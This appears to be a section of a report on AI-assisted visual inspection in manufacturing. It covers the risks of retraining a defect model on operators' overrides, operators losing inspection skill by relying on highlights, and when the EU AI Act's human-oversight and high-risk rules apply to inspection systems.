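*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond et al., 2025) suggests showing operators' corrections on a timeline beside other events. Engineers might then notice that overrides began after a change of material, or that defects recur at regular intervals. The proposal comes from workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a production line.

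### Retraining the model from overrides

Operators' decisions can serve as training labels, as in inspection by exception. In the project Rožanec and colleagues describe, choosing images carefully reduced the amount of labelling, although the size of the reduction depended on the product and the selection method.

On the line of 100,000, operators with highlights approve about 1,907 products that the model had failed. Only 56 of these approvals (3%) are wrong, but those 56 products are 12% of all the defective ones that the model had caught, and 49 of them had a misplaced highlight. If the plant adds images of these 56 to the training data as good products, the model may learn to pass similar defects, which would then reach customers without review.

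The labels for defective products are even less reliable. Operators reject about 533 failed products, of which 139 are good, so about a quarter of the new "defective" labels would be wrong. A classifier trained on them may repeat the operators' mistakes. Its agreement with the operators would then rise, and a manager might take this as proof that retraining had worked.

To avoid this, the plant can retrain only on overrides confirmed by a physical test or by a second person who hasn't seen the verdict or highlight. It also needs a fixed set of products of known condition that is never used for training. Before a new version of the model goes into use, it should match the old one on this set for every type of defect. Overrides of products the model failed contain no examples of defects it missed, so the plant should add defects found in audits and returns to the training data.

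### Loss of inspection skill

See and colleagues warn that automation can turn inspection from an active task into passive supervision, in which vigilance declines further. Oppermann and colleagues worry that workers who depend on AI will gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose faults. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how much skill inspectors lose.

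A plant can measure this itself by repeating the no-AI part of the trial every six months with fresh products of similar difficulty. If unaided detection falls while detection with highlights stays the same, operators are becoming more dependent on the highlights and may be less able to find defects that the model misses or marks in the wrong place. New employees need particular attention because someone who has always worked with highlights may never have learned to search a whole product.

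Regularly inspecting without the model, then seeing the correct answers, would give operators practice and prepare them for days when the model is out of service. The plant could use its audit samples for this, with some known defects added so that operators have something to find.

### When EU rules on human oversight apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override its output.

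Most systems that look for scratches or missing components will probably not count as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the two groups that do, with the dates fixed by an amendment in force since 27 July 2026:

| High-risk group | When an inspection system might belong to it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as workforce management | An AI tool uses the inspection log to evaluate operators | 2 December 2027 |
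| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, and their safety components | The inspection software is itself such a product or a safety component of one | 2 August 2028 |

A camera does not become a component of a medical device just by inspecting it in a factory. The rules for machinery are less clear. CMS lists machinery among the products with the 2028 date, but AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes a provisional agreement in May to exempt AI in machinery from double regulation. A company that sells inspection AI as a safety function of a machine should check the final text.

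Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring and performance evaluation among the Annex III uses. A plant that adds a model to predict its inspectors' fatigue or rate their vigilance could therefore face high-risk duties for that model, even if it has none for its defect detector.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under these duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Whatever the risk category, organisations that use AI must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. For inspectors, this could include training on what a misplaced highlight looks like.
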